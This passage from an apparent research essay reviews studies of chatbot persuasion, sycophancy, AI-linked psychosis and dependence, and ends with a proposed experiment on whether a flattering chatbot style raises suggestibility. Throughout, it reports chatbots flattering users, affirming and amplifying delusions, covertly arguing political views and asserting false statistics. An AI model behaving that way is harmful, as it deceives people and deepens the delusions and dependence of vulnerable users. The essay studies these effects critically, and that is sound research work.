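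Two personal factors significantly predicted susceptibility. In the shopping scenarios, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to move towards harmful options. In the emotional scenarios, people with a stronger sense of obligation to return favours and follow social norms made better choices. Greater trust in AI and unemployment were associated with worse shopping decisions, but not significantly. Sabour and colleagues tested many factors, so one or two could easily have reached significance by chance. They measured personality, social support and susceptibility to online scams, but not hypnotic suggestibility.

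### Facts and arguments

The largest experiments on AI persuasion provide much better evidence about the role of reasons. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinions. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions. Some models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, while others were told to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or provide plenty of facts and evidence.

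The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the instruction to use facts moved them by 10.6. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens sympathetically and discusses personal experiences. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points on average. Across instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

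Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. They lasted nine minutes on average, long enough to include many more facts than the message, so their advantage may not be due to rapport. More than a third of the immediate effect remained a month later, so participants weren't just being polite to the chatbot.

People who believe a chatbot's false statistic have been misinformed, which is harmful, but they have still responded to an argument. When instructed to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. This drop doesn't show that people were responding to suggestion, which works regardless of the quality of reasons. People can only respond to how good a reason seems, and they had no easy way to check dozens of claims in a few minutes.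 Telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so falsehood wasn't what persuaded people.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested possible causes of persuasion by removing them one at a time. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had a GPT-4 chatbot argue against it. Each person rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

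| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.9 |
| Chatbot informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Chatbot gives short replies | 13.8 |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers disclose that the chatbot will try to persuade | 9.1 |
| Chatbot uses no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version's effect differed clearly from that of the ordinary version, and it was about two-thirds smaller. Its conversations had as much rapport as the ordinary ones, more appeals to empathy and far more stories and metaphors, so in these respects they were the most like a hypnotist's talk. The informing version had much less rapport than the ordinary version but about as much evidence, and it worked as well.

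This is strong evidence that facts and arguments caused most of the drop in belief, but the comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so rapport could have contributed a little. Belief also fell by 3.8 points when the chatbot gave no evidence, compared with 1.4 points in a separate experiment where people discussed unrelated topics such as cats and dogs. The chatbot that gave no evidence still told people their theory was false, so some may have deferred to it or answered politely, and a small response to suggestion is also possible.

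Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that more facts are better, but Costello and colleagues' are less clear. The short replies contained about 8.5 fewer claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, yet the short version did slightly better than the ordinary one. The two studies counted claims differently and covered different topics, but the relevance of the facts may matter more than their number.

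One result doesn't fit this pattern. *Just the Facts* and Hackenburg and colleagues' work measured only the opinions people reported, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also measured behaviour, such as signing a petition. How much people said they had learned from a conversation strongly predicted how far their attitudes changed, but not whether they acted. Instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes and the worst ways to change behaviour. Something other than information evidently gets people to act. It could be suggestion, but a direct request is a more obvious explanation, because people often sign petitions just to be agreeable.

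### Eight weeks of quiet influence

A single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot doesn't closely resemble the cases that worry people, in which someone talks to a familiar chatbot for weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue subtly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

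Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion grew over time.

The hidden persuasion had a smaller effect partly because only 60 per cent of the people assigned to it had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage the topic. If the other 40 per cent were unaffected, the average effect on the 60 per cent was about 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

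This is reassuring about subtle remarks dropped into conversations about holidays and spreadsheets, but less so about someone who discusses a theory every night with a sycophantic chatbot. That person hears far more about the subject, and the chatbot argues for their view, whereas the chatbot in the study argued against people's views.

### Warmth and flattery with the facts held constant

To find out whether style itself changes beliefs, researchers have to vary a chatbot's style without also varying its factual claims, which is difficult. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised models' error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the question included one of the user's beliefs. People who believe more falsehoods after talking to a warm chatbot may simply have heard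 more of them.

Many studies of sycophancy do not separate the effect of flattery from the effect of the opinion that comes with it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which sycophantic chatbots made people surer of their own side in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. But a chatbot that tells someone they were right is giving an opinion as well as a compliment, and people who ask for a second opinion and get a favourable one have some reason to feel surer.

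*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* comes closest to separating suggestion from argument. Across three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either supported or challenged their views. Short conversations with the supportive chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while the challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that the third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation, and that the one-sided presentation of facts was mainly responsible for the changes in attitude, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

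Flattery may be less persuasive than it looks, at least about politics. It did seem to affect how people saw themselves, because they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. A user who comes to feel chosen or uniquely perceptive might be an extreme case of the same effect. But people can believe a compliment for ordinary reasons, especially when it comes from a source that seems knowledgeable.

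Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found no clear effect of sycophancy on how often people changed their opinions. They assigned 200 people to discuss subjects such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot, ranging from one that put accuracy first to one that agreed with almost everything. People who used the accurate version were more likely to lose some confidence than those who used the ordinary version, and they found the chatbot less respectful.

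With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The ordinary version was also quite sycophantic. On one standard test, it agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the accurate version and 90 per cent for the most agreeable one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* similarly rated ordinary chatbots as flattering and agreeable on average over 30 decision tasks, so when a study compares a sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one, the ordinary one is often sycophantic too.

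The evidence on warmth is mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) proposes that warmth makes people rely on chatbots subconsciously, which is close to suggestion. It also cites a study in which warmth made a chatbot seem less risky but didn't make people more willing to accept it.

Style could still matter a great deal by determining which chatbot people talk to. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Flattery can therefore strengthen a belief indirectly,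 because someone who keeps returning to a pleasant chatbot will hear more of its one-sided arguments.

One-sided arguments can take a person a long way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a strange theory is true, which is odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot offers a supporting point that seems twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, so the odds double. After five such points, they are

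(1 × 2⁵) to 9 = 32 to 9,

or about 78 per cent. Each step is correct if the chatbot is choosing its points fairly and the points are independent. The mistake is in not allowing for everything the chatbot has left out. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, since an ideal Bayesian is someone who always adjusts their beliefs exactly as the evidence warrants. If people who reason this well can spiral, then a delusional spiral is not evidence of hypnosis.

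### Expectations about the AI

People's beliefs about a chatbot somewhat change its influence. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people in total and found that the chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs by about two points more for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. But it still reduced them by nearly 11 points in people whose trust was well below average. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and others in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as people who knew it was an AI, so the effect doesn't depend on being in awe of AI.

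People with this kind of trust expect the chatbot's statements to be correct. That differs from response expectancy, which is what people expect to happen to them, such as their arm rising during hypnosis. To test response expectancy properly, researchers would have to change those expectations.

Announcing hypnosis makes people respond more to suggestions. The closest comparison in these experiments is the version in which Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds. That announcement had no clear effect, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The comparison is imperfect, because hearing that someone will try to persuade you is different from expecting them to succeed, and it may put you on your guard.

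Flattery might make people less guarded. In the political experiments on sycophancy, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. This would make a one-sided set of facts more convincing, but the effect would come from how people judge the source, as it does when they read a newspaper they agree with politically.

### How the change felt, and who changed most

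Costello and colleagues asked people to explain their change of mind. Most of those whose belief had fallen mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned trust in the AI, as we would expect if argument had persuaded them. But the researchers asked what people had found persuasive about the chatbot's comments, which assumes that the comments had persuaded them and leaves no obvious way to report doubts that seemed to come from nowhere. It would have been more informative to have people rate how involuntary the change felt, as in hypnosis research.

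In an earlier experiment, the chatbot had a larger effect on people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. The researchers measured this trait about 12 days after the conversation, so some people might have described themselves as more open-minded because they had changed their minds. If the trait did increase the effect, that fits argument better than suggestion, which should work about equally well on people who care about evidence and people who don't.

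However, high responders are a small minority, so an experiment could find that facts matter most on average even if a chatbot's imagery strongly affected some of them. Chan et al., Sabour et al. and Costello et al. all looked for traits that made people easier to influence, but they could not identify high responders without a hypnosis scale.

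## Which users have been most affected so far?

Studies of people who have had problems with chatbots have covered psychosis, loneliness, attachment and trust. None of the four main studies reports scores for absorption, dissociation or hypnotic suggestibility, though a few of their findings concern fairly similar traits.

### People at risk of psychosis

The best-measured link is with early signs of psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants filled in a screening questionnaire about possible early symptoms and how much distress these caused. A distress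 score of 20 or more counted as elevated risk, although only a clinician can establish that someone is at high risk.

People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but among the 846 people who had, those at elevated risk used it more often and in more personal ways. An odds ratio of 2 in the table means the odds were twice as high in the elevated-risk group.

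| | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Typical session lasts over 30 minutes | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 |
| Has discovered secret truths through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% | 5.76 |
| AI tells them things only they can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% | 4.12 |
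| AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.32 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in session length. The paper's abstract lists long sessions among the significant differences, but the results don't support this. The at-risk group came back more often, but deep absorption seems most likely in long sessions, so the survey gives no clear sign that this group was unusually absorbed.

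The last three rows come from a set of 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Scores on these statements correlated at 0.40 with scores on the psychosis questionnaire, which is stronger than the correlation between absorption and hypnotic suggestibility. But the statements and the questionnaire overlap. Someone who believes that other people are plotting against them may say so on both, whether or not a chatbot has influenced them.

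Most people rejected most of the statements. On a scale where 2 means "disagree" and 3 is neutral, the average answer was about 2.3 in the elevated-risk group and 1.6 in the low-risk group. The statement with the most agreement described AI as basically a way for the powerful to run the world; 30.7 per cent of the elevated-risk group and 14.7 per cent of the low-risk group agreed. Agreeing with it could reflect a delusion or a political opinion about technology companies.

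Psychosis risk also fails to identify many of the people who have these experiences. Of the 121 people who agreed that AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful, 53 (44 per cent) were in the low-risk group, so a warning aimed only at people with high psychosis scores would have missed them.

None of the statements is about thoughts or movements that seem to happen by themselves. The closest is that AI tries to read or manipulate the person's thoughts, but people can suspect this without feeling any loss of control. People with schizophrenia also tend to have normal or low hypnotic suggestibility. If psychosis risk is what makes users vulnerable, many of the most affected may be no more hypnotizable than average.

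Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell whether chatbots worsened people's symptoms or people with symptoms turned to chatbots. They note that such conversations could also help, for example if a chatbot gently challenged a belief or encouraged someone to see a professional.

### Patients in their first episode

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed a rise in patients with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues then searched the centre's records for words such as "ChatGPT". Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they found 28 cases of "AI psychosis", defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use, among 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026.

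Three raters classified the patients by reading their medical notes, according to an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Besides the 28 cases, they found 17 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use seemed neutral. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

Of the patients with AI psychosis, 61 per cent were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29 per cent of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in early psychosis are vulnerable because their experiences are confusing and they are "hungry for answers". But age might explain some of the difference. Young adults are more likely than older people to have a first episode and are among the keenest users of AI. The comparison group had no record of using a chatbot, so it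 may well have been older.

A first episode is also not necessarily one that a chatbot started. A Chinese news report by 刘 (2026), *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状*, gives the full breakdown of how the raters judged the chatbot's role:

| Chatbot's role | Share of the 28 cases |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: strengthened existing symptoms by affirming distorted ideas | 64% |
| Object: became the subject of the delusion | 21% |
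| Catalyst: new symptoms appeared during use | about 11% |
| Co-author: built a harmful fantasy with the user over time | 0% |

The remaining patient fitted none of these. The "catalyst" figure is only three people. Amplification fits better with the idea that chatbots reinforce beliefs than with the idea that they plant them, as a hypnotist would.

The raters found no co-authors, which is surprising because jointly built fantasies are common in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected. The sources probably explain the difference, since doctors write down what a patient believes but seldom who wrote which message. The rating system has also not been clinically validated.

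Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024. But about 57 per cent of the study period came after that release, so a steady rate would have produced about 16 cases in that time. Growing chatbot use and awareness among doctors could account for the eight additional cases.

The 28 cases amount to about one in 7,700 patients over more than three years. This is probably an undercount, since the search could find only patients whose notes mentioned AI. Other evidence also suggests severe cases are rare. Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that the psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* estimates that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 people are affected each year, depending on how strict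 the definition is. High responders are far more common than that, so even if everyone affected were a high responder, nearly all high responders would be unaffected.

### Dependent and lonely users

Many more people become dependent on a chatbot without becoming delusional. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text or either the engaging or the formal voice personality described earlier. They also varied whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the end they measured emotional dependence, meaning how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how upset they were without it.

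Dependence was mostly low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who were already more dependent at that point tended to remain so. Final dependence was also higher in people who:

- spent more time with the chatbot each day (coefficient 0.10)
- had used companion chatbots before the study (0.12)
- trusted the chatbot more (0.13).

These coefficients don't show which factor matters most, because the factors are measured on different scales. They also don't establish causes. Participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have led to longer chats. The researchers measured trust in the chatbot only at the end, so dependence may have increased that too. The researchers describe these trait findings as exploratory.

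The random assignment provides better evidence about style. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used the engaging voice were slightly less dependent than those who used text (−0.11), as were people who used the formal voice (−0.07). These differences faded with heavy use. The engaging voice therefore didn't make people noticeably more dependent than the formal one. But people with the engaging voice talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and adjusting for time could hide some of the voice's effect if it increases dependence by keeping people talking. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, far less than someone in a delusional spiral.

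Loneliness and attachment matter too, though their role is less clear. In Fang and colleagues' study, people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, but lonely people may talk more, and the study had no group without a chatbot. A stronger tendency to become attached to others predicted later loneliness (0.11), but Fang and colleagues don't report that it predicted dependence. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites other research that has linked problematic use to low self-esteem and to attachment anxiety, a persistent worry about being rejected or abandoned.

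Wanting company differs from absorption and dissociation. Emotional avoidance, a tendency to shy away from one's own feelings, is the trait in the trial that seems closest to dissociation. It predicted loneliness (0.07), but people can avoid their feelings without having memory gaps or losing their sense of control.

### Daydreamers and role-players

The finding closest to absorption comes from Shen and colleagues' own study. They searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use and analysed 334 entries in which people described their own experience. Three coders read samples and agreed well on how to classify them. Shen and colleagues classified 125 entries as escapist role-play, in which people prefer a fictional world to their own lives. Another 86 concerned companions, and 13 were "epistemic rabbit holes", in which the attraction was knowledge. The rest had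 no clear type.

Maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life, came up in 22 entries, and the researchers associate it with role-play. If all 22 were of the role-play type, they would make up about 18 per cent of that type. One person who had long struggled with such daydreams found that a chatbot made them far more intense. Another built a version of a celebrity crush that imitated his way of speaking.

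These people resemble the fantasy-prone high responders in early hypnosis research. But fantasy proneness is only weakly related to hypnotic suggestibility, which means many keen daydreamers would be no more hypnotizable than average. Reddit posts also can't show how common maladaptive daydreaming is among users who don't have a problem.

Shen and colleagues attribute compulsive use mainly to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with very little effort. This is almost the opposite of hypnosis, because the user picks the character, the plot and the tone, and changes them at will. Many users described a loss of control, and 45 of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms reported failed attempts to cut down. But someone who deletes an app and then downloads it again knows that they are doing it, whereas in hypnosis an action seems to happen by itself.

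The coders could add new categories as they read the posts, yet their list of symptoms does not include trance, lost time or feelings of unreality. This is only weak evidence that such experiences are rare, because the researchers had searched for words like "addiction" and "hooked", which people who felt hypnotised might not have used.

### Do delusional spirals look like hypnosis?

Role-players usually know that their characters are fictional. Delusional spirals are more serious and are the cases people most often compare to hypnosis. They differ from hypnosis in how they begin, how long they last, what people believe about them and how they end.

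| | Hypnosis | Delusional spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Minutes | From a night or two to months |
| Duration | Usually the session, though some responses wait for a later cue | Days to months, including time away from the chatbot |
| Insight | People usually know that the hypnotist suggested the experience | People take the belief to be true |
| Reversal | The hypnotist cancels the suggestions and ends the session | Sleep, time away, doubt or medication, sometimes with relapses |

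Insight is probably the most important difference between hypnotic suggestion and a delusional spiral with a chatbot. A student who hears a mosquito because of a hypnotic suggestion knows where the idea came from and can rate, a few minutes later, how real it seemed. Someone in a spiral has usually lost that perspective. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, a first-person account, Anthony Tan recalls whispering to an old man beside him, whom he addressed as "Mr. President", that the man's cat was really an artificial intelligence. Hypnotic suggestions don't normally spread to other beliefs, but by then Tan's delusions had spread from the chatbot to the people and animals around him.

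Hypnotists can also produce false beliefs. The closest laboratory parallel to a delusion comes from experiments where people saw a stranger in the mirror, but the hypnotist supplied that one belief and later removed it. By contrast, the young woman who thought she could reach her dead brother needed a week in hospital, and her delusions came back three months later.

One pseudonymous forum user has described an experience that sounds more like hypnosis. They had heard about chatbots developing personas and set out to study them. By their own account, they fell completely into an altered state before getting out of it. They reported losing voluntary control of their movements, being unable to contain their emotions and seeing colours more vividly than usual.

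Losing control of one's movements resembles what hypnotised people report, but the movements that feel involuntary to them are ones the hypnotist has suggested, such as a sinking arm. The user didn't mention any chatbot message that suggested these changes. They had also heard other people's stories first, so they may have expected something strange to happen.

The user concluded that hypnosis was a poor fit and that mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood, seemed closer. They had impulsively bought piles of books on philosophy, mathematics and the occult, and had become convinced that everything was connected. They still thought something more than mania was involved, and compared the state to shamanism and the effects of ketamine and mescaline.

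This is one person's view of their own illness, formed partly in discussion with strangers, so it can't settle the question. But it shows why feelings of involuntariness need careful interpretation. In mania, ideas can arrive so fast that they seem to come from outside, and a user could easily think the chatbot caused an effect that the mania produced.

### How two sides can build one belief

The main alternative explanation to hypnosis is that the user and the chatbot strengthen each other's claims. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) named this after *folie à deux* (French for "madness of two"), a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They assume only that a chatbot can play the part of someone with beliefs, not that it has any.

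The process starts with a chatbot whose training has made it inclined to agree. A user mentions a suspicion, for example that colleagues are talking about them, and the chatbot fluently and confidently treats it as reasonable. The user becomes surer and says so. The chatbot's next reply is based partly on that message, so it adapts to a more suspicious user. The reply sounds to the user like a second opinion, but it largely repeats their own.

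Isolation makes this worse, because friends and relatives would normally express some doubt. People with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot that can't reject them, and so have fewer chances to test their ideas on anyone else. Dohnány and colleagues also point out that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. People can have any of these vulnerabilities without being unusually responsive to suggestion.

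To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with higher or lower paranoia. Another played the chatbot, in one of six styles that ranged from encouraging paranoia to asking open questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But no human took part, and a model that adapts to its partner may do so in either role. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can occur in text, but not whether a person would be drawn into it.

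Mehta and colleagues looked for the same loop in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions. Deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical, so they used Granger causality, a test from economics, to check whether the chatbot's earlier messages helped predict the user's next one beyond what the user's own earlier messages already predicted. The chatbot's messages did improve the prediction, which is why the model with influence in both directions fitted the data better.

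Their estimates also show how influence builds up. The effect of a delusional chatbot message on the user has a half-life of 0.81 turns, so about 42 per cent of it remains one turn later. If the chatbot endorses the delusion at every turn, the leftovers add up to

1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 1.7

times the influence of a single message. The user's own delusional messages fade more slowly, with a half-life of 2.40 turns. About 75 per cent of their influence remains after one turn, and the same sum comes to about four. For the chatbot's influence on itself, it is slightly more than four.

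The user and the chatbot are therefore each influenced for longer by their own messages than by the other's, although not always more strongly. A user who has announced a discovery twenty times has a position to maintain, and a chatbot that has confirmed it twenty times keeps producing text consistent with those confirmations. In a hypnosis session, by contrast, one side gives the suggestions and the other responds.

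The model also gives a rough measure of how much users differ in susceptibility. On average, a delusional chatbot message initially raised the log-odds of a delusional reply by 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.62 between people. If the effect is normally distributed, it falls between 0.63 and 1.87 for about two-thirds of people, which means a single message would multiply their odds of a delusional reply by about 1.9 to 6.5.

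That is a real difference, but the chatbots' responses to their users varied far more (a standard deviation of 2.39). With only 19 people, these figures are imprecise. The sample also includes only people who had already become delusional, not users who heard the same messages and dismissed them, so the true range of susceptibility is probably much wider.

### Why the cases don't reveal a susceptible type

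We can't safely conclude from the published cases that absorption or dissociation put these users at risk, even though many of them seem imaginative and some describe feeling detached or unreal.

Sleep loss can cause feelings of unreality and, if it lasts long enough, hallucinations. Long nights with a chatbot cause sleep loss, and people who can't sleep have more time to chat. Someone who seems highly dissociative while short of sleep may show ordinary levels of dissociation after a week of rest.

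Mania makes it even harder to tell what came first. It reduces the need for sleep, makes people talkative and gives them grand ideas, so a person who is becoming manic may well send hundreds of messages a night about a great discovery. The chat log would then show heavy use followed by delusions, which would make the chatbot look like the cause even though the mania caused both. Mania could distort the results of Mehta and colleagues' model in the same way.

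Selection bias can make a trait appear linked to delusions even if it has no effect. Suppose that 30 per cent of 10,000 heavy users are high in absorption, and that 1 per cent of users become delusional whether or not they have the trait. That gives 30 cases with high absorption and 70 without. Suppose also that people high in absorption write longer, more vivid chats, and that 20 per cent of them share their chats with researchers, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The researchers would then receive six logs from the first group and seven from the second, so 46 per cent of their cases would be high in absorption, compared with 30 per cent of all heavy users.

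Finally, an episode can change how people answer questions about themselves. Someone who has spent months in an invented world may score higher on absorption than they would have before. If they have read that chatbots hypnotise people, they may also remember the experience as more trance-like than it was. Medication could affect their answers too.

Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, which could show whether symptoms or sleep loss began before the long conversations did. But to learn whether the affected users were unusually suggestible, researchers would need suggestibility tests taken before those users became ill, along with tests of similar heavy users who stayed well.

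## What experiment would show whether chatbot style raises suggestibility?

No published study appears to have both measured people's hypnotic suggestibility and varied a chatbot's style. The experiment proposed here would do both, and nearly all of its methods are ones psychologists already use. People would take a suggestibility test, talk some weeks later to either a plain chatbot or one with a mirroring, flattering, image-rich style, and then respond to standard suggestions. If that style works like a hypnotic induction, people who talked to the second chatbot should respond more to the suggestions.

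### The first session

The first session takes place online at least three weeks before the chat, under a different study name. The sessions are separated because absorption predicts suggestibility better when people complete both measures in one sitting. Participants fill in questionnaires on absorption, dissociation and compliance (how readily they give in to other people). Then they take the Phenomenological Control Scale, which never mentions hypnosis. The questionnaires come first so that responding to the scale's suggestions, such as feeling a magnetic force between their hands, doesn't change how participants describe themselves.

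Some online participants don't follow the recorded instructions. Schiltenwolf and colleagues excluded 57 of their 357 participants for finishing too quickly to have listened to them. Imaizumi and Suzuki asked people whether they had held out their arms and closed their eyes, and excluded 69 of 330 based on this and similar checks. A month later, 253 of the remaining 261 came back, but the same checks excluded another 101.

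Excluding people after the chat could bias the results, because an absorbing or annoying chatbot could affect who pays attention. The researchers should therefore apply these checks in the first session, then assign people to groups at random and analyse everyone they assigned.

### Two chatbots with the same facts

In the second session, participants type to a chatbot for half an hour about a subject few people feel strongly about, such as tides. The chatbot has a plain version and a rich version, which use the same model, ask the same questions and present the same prewritten facts in the same order. The plain version might say, "Most coasts have two high tides a day." The rich version might say, "You saw that the beach had vanished by lunchtime, and that was perceptive. Picture the water sliding over the sand, drawing back, and sliding in again. Most coasts have two high tides a day."

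The plain replies need padding to match the rich ones in length, for example by restating each fact in other words. Praise always makes a claim about the user, but the two versions can still make the same claims about tides. The rich style combines mirroring, praise and imagery, so a positive result wouldn't show which of them mattered. It makes sense to test the combination first and test each element separately only if the combination has an effect.

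Half of each style group reads beforehand that the conversation is a form of hypnosis, and the other half reads that it is a lesson. This copies the comparison in *Does 'hypnosis' by any other name smell as sweet?* The lesson groups matter more, because ordinary chatbot conversations aren't labeled as hypnosis.

Another group has a shorter plain chat and then listens to a standard recorded induction. This is the positive control, a condition that should produce the effect if the experiment can detect it. If the recording doesn't raise suggestibility, the researchers can't conclude much from a chatbot's failure to raise it.

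### What the researchers measure afterwards

After the chat, everyone hears the same recorded suggestions, with no further induction. The seven suggestions on the Carleton scale would be suitable because people rate how involuntary each response felt. Some, such as a stiff arm and amnesia, resemble suggestions from the first session, but that shouldn't bias the comparison because every group hears them. A synthetic voice could deliver the suggestions, as it did in Imaizumi and Suzuki's study. The main outcome, which the researchers should register in advance, is the number of suggestions that a person both passes and experiences as involuntary. They also report the number of passes alone, because a rise in passes without a rise in involuntariness would suggest that people were being polite.

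The chatbot also makes one suggestion during the conversation, worded the same way in both styles: "As you read this, one of your hands may begin to feel warmer than the other." Afterwards, people rate how strongly they noticed a warm hand and five sensations the chatbot never mentioned, such as an itchy nose. Each person's score is the warm-hand rating minus the average of the other five, which corrects for people who rate every sensation highly. The plain group shows how many people notice a warm hand just because a sentence drew their attention to it.

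At the end, the researchers ask everyone to type the word "tide" as many times as they are willing to, which measures compliance directly. Orne's push-up demonstration showed how readily people in experiments do as they are told, and the rich chatbot might make them even more compliant. If it increases typing and passes but not involuntariness, it has probably made people more cooperative rather than more suggestible.

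### Checking that only the style changed

Instructions meant to change one feature of a chatbot often change others. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) compared a persuasive chatbot that adapted to people's bodily signals with one that didn't. Their replies were about equally long, but 68 per cent of the adaptive chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent of the other's. The adaptive chatbot's conversations were also slightly shorter. People found it more persuasive, but it is unknown whether asking fewer questions contributed. In a pilot for the proposed experiment, the researchers should count questions, turns, words and factual claims, and adjust the instructions until the two versions match on all four.

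They also need evidence that the styles differ as intended. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a short questionnaire that can measure part of this. They began with 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour and tested them on 877 people in three samples, who read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. Eight statements survived, in three groups:

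- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint
- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation.

Responses to the eight items were consistent with one another, with an internal reliability of 0.86 in the second sample and 0.83 in the third. People also gave higher scores to chatbots that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic. On a scale from 1 to 5, these chatbots averaged 4.09 in the second sample, compared with 2.70 for those instructed to be less sycophantic, a gap of 2.32 standard deviations. In the third sample, the gap was 1.57 standard deviations. One measure of how well the three groups of items fitted the data fell just short of the usual standard, apparently because two of the agreement items are so similar.

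The proposed experiment should produce smaller gaps than these, because Rehani and colleagues' less sycophantic chatbot challenged the user's views, while the plain chatbot would just explain tides. The scale also doesn't measure imagery or mirroring. Human judges would have to count the images, and the researchers could measure mirroring with the convergence score that Blevins used on ChatGPT conversations.

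Too much flattery from the rich chatbot could also make people distrust it, and any hypnotic effect could disappear. Rehani and colleagues' participants trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two samples) and excited ones more (0.24 and 0.25). The pilot should aim for warmth and enthusiasm without fawning.

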